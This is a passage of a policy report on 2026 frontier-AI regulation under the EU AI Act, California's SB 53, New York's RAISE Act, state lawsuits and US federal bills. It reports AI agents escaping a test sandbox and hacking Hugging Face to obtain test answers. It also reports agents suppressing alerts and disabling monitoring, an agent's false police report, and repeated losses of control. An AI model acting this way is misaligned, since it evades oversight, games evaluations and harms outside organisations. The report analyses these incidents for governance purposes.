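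The Code also requires outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception could apply often, since few organisations can test models for biological weapons risks. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because developers only have to publish summaries, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risk.

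### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one most relevant to mass harm. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, published that August.

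Developers must meet these duties even if they do not sign the Code, which is voluntary. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, a developer that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Meta, which has not signed, therefore has more freedom in its methods but probably more paperwork, because it has to explain from scratch why those methods are good enough.

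### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of 20 billion euros, that would be 600 million euros. Withdrawal might cost such a company more, but it would do little to stop people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

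The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough.

On 24 August 2026 the office sent its first formal requests for information. The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

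The first serious dispute is over events in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered, among other topics, whether developers test their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

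Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson said in December that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission has not announced any fine under these rules.

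Both break-ins happened during tests, and it is unclear whether the Act covers tests. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* states that research and development before a model's release are exempt. Lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. People familiar with the Commission's thinking suggest that the break-ins may still show a failure to assess risks properly. This argument seems stronger if the company was already selling the model, because the exemption covers only work done before release.

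If the exemption covers all testing, the Act would not apply during a period when a developer has its most capable model and may not yet have built the safeguards for it. A thief can steal a model's weights before its release, and a model can attack a hospital's network from inside a laboratory as easily as from a customer's computer.

The AI Office is small for this work. In spring 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports. The office also gets outside help from a scientific panel of 60 members, which held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's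 *AI Scientific Panel*. Employees of AI companies can report violations through a confidential channel, which may be more useful than another questionnaire because they know about issues the office has not asked about.

### Why the technical standards came late

For most products in the EU, the law sets a goal, such as a lift that does not fall, and a *harmonised standard* describes how to reach it. The Commission first asks the European standards organisations to write the standard. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies. A committee of experts, many of them from industry, writes a draft. The national bodies comment and vote, and the Commission checks whether the result fits the law. Once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law that the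 standard covers.

The AI Act relies on such standards for *high-risk systems*. These include software for hiring and credit decisions, and AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas or water supplies. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act. It wanted them by April 2025, but the committee missed that date by a wide margin.

There were several reasons. The subject was new, and the committee had to write rules on everything from data quality to human oversight that would suit both a medical device and an exam-marking program. It couldn't simply adopt existing international standards, because these mostly help an organisation manage risks to itself, while the Act protects people a system might harm. The committee also worked by consensus, which is slow, and many of the experts had other jobs. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to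 let some drafts skip a final vote, hoping to have the main standards ready in late 2026.

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and companies complained that they could not prepare for requirements that nobody had specified. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that made the rules' start date depend on when the standards were ready. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the deadline. It postponed most of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also gave the AI Office authority over many systems made by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model.

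The Omnibus did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. They have no harmonised standard either, but they had the Code, which independent experts wrote in less than a year and the AI Office could use without waiting for national standards bodies to vote. The delay does affect the security of power grids and waterworks. Their operators have other cybersecurity duties, but until December 2027 the Act will not require the AI that helps keep these services safe to meet its standards of accuracy and resistance to attack.

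### The exemption for weapons

Under *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether an army, an intelligence agency or a private contractor uses them. The Act therefore does not prohibit a European company from building the swarm of 1,000 drones that hunts people in a town, or France from using AI in its nuclear command system.

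Recital 24, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, gives two main reasons. The first is that the EU's treaties leave national security to each country, so the EU has little authority over it. The second is that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Relying on international law is less reassuring because the Geneva talks have not yet produced specific rules on autonomous weapons.

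The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same system to armies and hospitals, the Act still covers that system. A developer that offers a general-purpose model to the public must still meet its four duties even if a defence ministry is also a customer. But the Act does not apply to a targeting system that the ministry builds on that model.

The Act therefore covers only part of the danger from AI weapons. It can require a developer to make its model less useful to someone planning a nerve-gas attack, but it adds nothing to the criminal laws EU countries already had against such attacks. It also does nothing about a government that wants AI weapons for itself.

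### Too heavy, or too soon out of date?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would hold back European AI, though Mistral still signed the Code. Their complaint was fair for the high-risk rules, because the standards did not exist and a small company making medical software, for example, could hardly comply without them. The Omnibus largely addressed this complaint.

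The objection that the rules are too burdensome is less convincing for the most capable models. A company that can spend tens of millions of euros on training can also pay for tests and a report, and the leading developers already did much of this under their own frameworks. But the burden could grow, because more ordinary models will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations as computing gets cheaper. Their developers will have to either take on the four duties or prove that their models are harmless. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold.

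Legislators anticipated another criticism, that a law agreed in 2023 cannot keep up with AI. Under Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, 10²⁵ is an "initial threshold" that the Commission is expected to adjust and supplement with tests of ability. The AI Office can also have experts revise the Code. Neither change requires the Parliament to pass a law, which can be slow. Even the Omnibus, which legislators rushed to finish before a deadline, took almost eight months.

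So far, nobody has shown that the faster route works under pressure. The Commission has not changed the threshold while developers turned to long reasoning and distillation, both of which weaken it. A revised Code would bind only the companies that accept it, and a developer that disliked stricter risk tiers could withdraw and try to prove compliance another way. Developers now have to send the Commission test results and incident reports, which the legislators of 2023 did not have. These could show which dangerous abilities appear in models below the threshold, if the AI Office also looks at models whose developers do not have to report.

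## California and New York: disclosure laws and lawsuits

California's and New York's AI laws mainly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither state has given an agency the power to order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, as the EU's AI Office can. Congress could still override both states' laws. In 2026 several states also sued OpenAI under laws that are not specific to AI.

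### The bill that California's governor rejected

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer would then have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. It could not have released the model if that risk was unreasonable. The bill would also have required a yearly outside audit. The Hill calls SB 1047 much stricter than the law that eventually replaced it.

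Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He asked for better evidence and objected that the bill's criteria were a model's size and cost, not where people would use it. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The same day, he announced that a group of academics would help the state develop "responsible guardrails" (Governor of California, 2024).

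Newsom's objection about size was partly fair, because SB 1047, like the EU's rules for general-purpose models, would have missed most specialised tools for biology and drug discovery. But the law he signed a year later counts operations in the same way, so this flaw can hardly have been decisive. The bigger difference is that the new law does not forbid developers from releasing a dangerous model. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and the second became law only after legislators softened it in response to industry opposition, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

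### What SB 53 requires

That law, SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026. Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025) says it aims to prevent people from using powerful models for harms such as building a bioweapon or shutting down a bank system. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025) explains that developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars have to disclose more than other developers. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little could therefore train a very capable model and avoid most of the law's duties.

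SB 53 defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

- it gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
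- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses these dangers, including in models that only its own staff use. Anthropic or OpenAI can still change a threshold if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law's main advance over the companies' voluntary promises is that breaking the version in force is now illegal. Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

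Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and any death or injury that results from stolen weights or from losing control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

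New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the text close to California's law.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
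| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over 500 million dollars | The same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over 1 billion dollars of property damage | The same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
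| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on these risks; large developers need an anonymous internal channel | No special protection |
| Maximum penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations |

### Two invented gas attacks

Suppose a man with some training in chemistry makes sarin with a frontier model's help on the steps where he would otherwise have failed. He releases the gas on a commuter train, killing eight people and seriously injuring 46. These 54 deaths and serious injuries exceed California's threshold, so the developer must report the attack within 15 days of discovering its model's role.

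Now suppose the train is slightly emptier. Seven people die, 41 suffer serious injuries, and cleaning the station costs 200 million dollars. The developer probably has no duty to report anything, because the deaths and serious injuries total 48 and nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, which only answered a customer's questions. The state has just as much need to know what went wrong, because the model's safeguards failed in the same way. But the developer would have to report a loss of control that broke one person's arm.

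The duty to have a framework depends less on luck, because it concerns foreseeable risks. Someone who can make enough sarin for one train can make enough for two, so a developer has to plan for this attack whichever train the attacker chooses. It would make sense to keep the high threshold for that duty and set a much lower one for reports, so that regulators can learn from near misses as well as disasters, as they do when airlines report them.

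The definition fits cyberattacks less well. If a hacker directs a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, the model has human oversight, so the attack may not count no matter how many hospital patients die. Business lost in a blackout may not count as property damage either, and SB 53 expressly excludes falls in share prices.

### What disclosure can prevent

Disclosure works best against carelessness and dishonesty. A company that has published its tests will find them harder to skip before a rushed release, especially if an employee can tell the attorney general without losing her job. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Outsiders can compare companies' frameworks and ask why a safeguard is missing.

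But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the safeguards themselves. A developer could publish a weak framework, follow it faithfully and release a model that helps people make sarin. The maximum penalty of 1 million dollars is also small. A company with annual revenue of 50 billion dollars takes in that much about every ten minutes, so the fine alone would not make it delay a product by even a day, though bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

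California also cannot adjust its law as quickly as the EU can adjust its threshold. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

### Private evaluators

Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September 2026 that try to establish AI auditing as a profession before audits are required. The lack of an established profession had stopped several earlier bills. A draft of SB 53 had required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but legislators removed the requirement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), business groups argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, without agreed procedures or rules of conduct.

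SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how a private body can qualify as an *independent verification organization*. Applicants must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems, and they propose the tests and measurements they would use. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, which the agency must open by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether a developer's internal controls meet state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

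SB 813 rests on the idea that the state should decide what it wants and leave the technical detail to specialists. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed a version of this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, governments would set the goals and license private regulators, and each company would have to choose one. If a biological test stopped distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones, a private body could replace it in weeks, while a legislature might need a year. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said he wanted standards from experts who could "nimbly adapt" to the technology.

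*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls California's version a voluntary framework, and developers do not have to hire an evaluator before releasing a model. Lau and colleagues report that Newsom signed another law that month requiring outside audits of companion chatbots to protect children. California has no such requirement for models that might help someone make a virus. Illinois legislators went further in May 2026 with SB 315, a bill requiring yearly outside audits of large frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

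### Will developers choose lenient evaluators?

Developers would have a reason to hire whoever is easiest to satisfy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage bonds and could go to another agency if they disliked the grade. The agencies gave their top grade to many bonds that later failed.

The first version of SB 813 would have made this temptation much worse. It let a developer defend itself against an injury claim by showing that a private body had certified the model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" an injury claim, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Developers therefore gain less from passing a lax audit, but they also gain less from passing a rigorous one. Without a legal reward or obligation, some may not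 buy an evaluation at all.

SB 813 also allows the developer to pay its evaluator at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This condition does not address the main pressure on the evaluator, which is the hope of being hired again next year. AB 1405 forbids auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have made them wait until 12 months after the audit.

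There is good evidence that a different arrangement works. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with 473 of these factories. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

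California could copy the random assignment and the central fund. Anthropic itself has suggested that governments or a common pool should pay evaluators. Rechecking would be harder than it is for chimney smoke, which an inspector can measure again, because experts do not yet agree on how to measure a model's help with a biological weapon. Two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions, so a lenient one would be hard to identify.

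### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and ran them in a *sandbox*, an isolated system that is supposed to have no route to the internet. The one exception was an internal service that fetched software from public libraries.

The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, according to OpenAI's account in KQED. They used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test and got into its servers with stolen login details and another previously unknown flaw. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and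 Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face detected and stopped it. OpenAI says it learned its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Nobody had instructed the models to leave the sandbox or attack another company. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign government had done the same thing, it would probably have broken American computer-crime law. But that law generally requires intent, and it is hard to find a person who intended what the models did, as it is when a drone kills civilians by mistake.

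SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody was killed or injured, and KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. It is debatable whether the exclusion applies, since it covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing for hacking. New York's law has a shorter deadline, but it would not have required a report either, because it defines an incident in much the same way.

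A later case looks closer to what legislators had in mind. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents already at work inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI also reported this under SB 53, because such reports are exempt from public records requests. The state only has to publish an anonymous yearly summary, starting in 2027.

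### The states go to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, citing two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people by promising secure sandboxes and constant oversight. A section of the Civil Code, dating from 1872, lets public officials act against a *public nuisance*, roughly an unreasonable interference with a community's health, safety or comfort. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the risky practices.

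His case depends on showing that the attack was foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards anyway and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified this problem, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other companies do face the same danger, but that does not answer the charge that OpenAI was careless.

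Four advocacy groups had already brought a wider case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs suing under this law must show that they lost money or property themselves.

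Florida has asked for more in a lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which Attorney General James Uthmeier filed on 1 June, before the break-in. The claims include deceptive practices, negligence and *strict liability*, which makes a defendant pay even if it took care, according to PPC Land (2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and keep minors off ChatGPT. He argued that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology (Stan (2026), *Stop calling it safe*; Walker and Lotz (2026), *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

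If a judge granted Florida's request, one state court would impose a licence on a company whose models people use worldwide. The court would also have to decide, without an agency's technical staff, who counts as independent and which safeguards are enough. Courts normally grant such orders only if harm is likely and money could not compensate for it. Uthmeier therefore has to forecast the danger, as a regulator would.

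Most of the other state cases have little to do with mass harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, and that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over its social networks.

### Can liability do the work of a rule?

The main advantage of liability after the fact is that legislators don't have to predict what will go wrong. In SB 53, legislators tried to list the incidents that matter, but they left out agents breaking into a website to cheat on a test. No legislator in 2025 was likely to write a rule against that. A nuisance law from 1872 may still cover it, much as the purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention covers a poison that nobody has invented yet.

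Liability also encourages developers to use what they know. OpenAI understands its sandboxes better than any official does, and if it expects to pay for the damage, it has a reason to fix weak points before anyone else finds them. Lawsuits can also reveal information. Bonta's office obtained the figure of more than 80 losses of control by investigating. SB 53's incident reports would have left out most of them unless somebody was hurt.

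However, a company that publishes its failures gives its opponents evidence. When KQED reported on the break-in in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped from tests. Other developers may have had fewer accidents or may not have disclosed them. If lawsuits mainly reach the companies that disclose failures, the others will learn to disclose less. Compulsory reporting of near misses would reduce this problem by making it risky to stay silent too.

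Lawsuits are also slow. In 2000, Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in Californian homes, and other local governments joined. The public nuisance claim succeeded, but the case did not end until 2019, when the manufacturers settled for $305 million. If a lawsuit filed in 2026 over an AI model took as long, it would end in 2045. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the victims would also have to prove that the model had made a difference and persuade a court that the developer should be liable for someone else's crime.

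The most serious weakness of liability is that a company can't pay for the largest disasters. Suppose a company could pay at most 100 billion dollars before going bankrupt, and its model might help cause a pandemic that did 50 trillion dollars of damage. A safeguard costing 1 billion dollars a year would lower the chance of that pandemic by one in 1,000 each year. It would prevent 50 billion dollars of expected damage a year, but it would save the company only 100 million dollars in expected payments, a tenth of its cost. If the company considered only liability, it would not buy the safeguard. Even a company with a stock-market value of a trillion dollars might have much less to pay victims, because its shares would collapse after the disaster.

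### Insurance and punitive damages

Legislators could require developers to carry insurance. Insurers would then have to pay for at least part of a disaster, so they would want to inspect a developer's safeguards before setting the premium. Insurance would also help with the problem of evaluators who are lenient because they hope to be rehired, since an insurer that is too lenient loses its own money.

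American nuclear power shows how much such a scheme can cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant operator buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all operators contribute to a common fund. The insurance and the fund would together provide about $16 billion, and the law limits what the industry owes beyond that. The Fukushima accident has cost roughly ten times as much. A pool of AI developers could probably cover a large cyberattack, but no insurance market could cover a pandemic. Insurers would also have to set prices without any record of past disasters. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

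The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a different remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts can award *punitive damages*, which go beyond the victim's loss and punish especially bad conduct. Weil would have courts award them in smaller cases, where the company can still pay, to charge it for the larger disaster it risked.

Suppose careless testing causes 1,000 minor break-ins for every attack that disables a national power grid. The grid attack does $1 trillion in damage, and the company can pay only $100 billion. Spreading the remaining $900 billion over the minor break-ins would add a charge of $900 million to each. The company would then face the full cost of its carelessness before the disaster happened, and could avoid the charge by testing more safely.

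This is the best available way to make liability work for catastrophes, but American courts would have to change their practice to adopt it. If a minor break-in did $10 million of damage, the punitive award would be 90 times the loss. The Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be constitutional. California also requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so ordinary carelessness would not be enough. Legislators could relax the state requirement, but not the constitutional limit.

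The calculation also requires an estimate of how many minor break-ins occur for each catastrophe, which is the kind of forecast that liability was supposed to make unnecessary. If the true number were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the correct amount to add would be 9 million dollars per break-in, which is less than the damage itself.

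## The United States Congress and White House: who may stop a model

Neither California nor New York can order a company to hold back a dangerous model. The federal government did so in June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two models within about a day. It used an export law because Congress has never passed a law on frontier models. Several bills and drafts would create a dedicated power to issue such orders. They differ on who would hold that power, what the holder would have to prove, and how much state law would survive.

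### A reporting duty that lasted 15 months

The first federal rule on frontier models required companies to report on them but gave nobody the power to stop a release. President Biden issued it in October 2023 as an executive order based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, so the order could cover specialised biology tools that the EU's and California's rules miss. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

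For the next year the main federal dispute was over state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order meant to curb state AI laws, but a president cannot repeal a state's statute, so the question went back to Congress.

### Two models switched off

The administration's attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills. In early June Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit models for safety tests 30 days before release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

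On 12 June the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a weaker model for the general public. The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model and threatened penalties, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The ban covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic called the ban a misunderstanding but said it could comply only by cutting off every customer.

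Amazon and other companies had warned that users could jailbreak the models, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and also existed in other companies' models. After two weeks of daily talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

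The government published neither its order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials had regularly sent such letters to chip exporters, but had never sent one that barred all foreigners worldwide.

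The letter worked quickly, which would matter in an emergency. But an export rule is poorly suited to this danger because it sorts users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American planning an attack could have kept using both models. Because outsiders did not know what Anthropic had to fix, other developers could not learn from the case.

OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted customers that same month, under pressure from the administration. The company called this the best way to work toward wider access but opposed making government approval the lasting norm, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the two episodes as a "de facto" licensing scheme. That seems fair, except that applicants in an ordinary licensing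 scheme know what they have to show.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for a proper procedure is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925). Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan and other cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three groups by computing, revenue and spending.

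| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from models used inside the company |
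| Very large frontier | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in that time | Continuous review by a licensed evaluator, with a report at least every six months |

The bill borrows its definition of catastrophic risk largely from California but requires more of the biggest companies. Unlike California's law, it would have minimum requirements for frameworks, set by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The licensed evaluator would judge whether the safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The test is sensible, but evaluators cannot yet apply it with numbers because nobody knows the probability of a disaster.

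Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The bill requires the under secretary to consider more efficient training methods, yet these are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let developers build dangerous models with less computing. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below its own threshold. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision, so it would not cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, whatever the model could do.

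Licensed review would also start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an evaluator. If the bill became law in March 2027 and the first suitable licence were issued that December, the duty to hire would not begin until December 2028.

The emergency power would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use without that waiting period if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It covers every frontier developer, including a start-up with no revenue. An order would also apply to later models trained largely on the suspended model's answers, so the company could not avoid it by distillation.

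The FRONTIER Act is not law. In September it was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### The other proposals

A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the escape that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the department could order emergency action against a system that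 could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Requiring the switch is useful in itself, since an order to shut down a model achieves little if the company has never practised doing it.

Three senators have been negotiating a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports what people close to the talks told Reuters in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled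 how strong the government's power would be or published any text.

They disagreed mainly over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants federal agencies to lead, with help from the National Laboratories and specialists in cybersecurity, biological defence and nuclear security, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Government scientists can use classified knowledge about weapons that private evaluators may not see, and a developer cannot replace them with someone more lenient. But Congress would have to pay for enough of them to test each new model in the few weeks before release. Otherwise, the government would have to either delay harmless models or approve some without full testing.

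The developers have their own proposals. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). On 10 June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic on 12 June (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

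In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill was milder than the FRONTIER Act on two important points: evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

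### A model that helps beginners grow a virus

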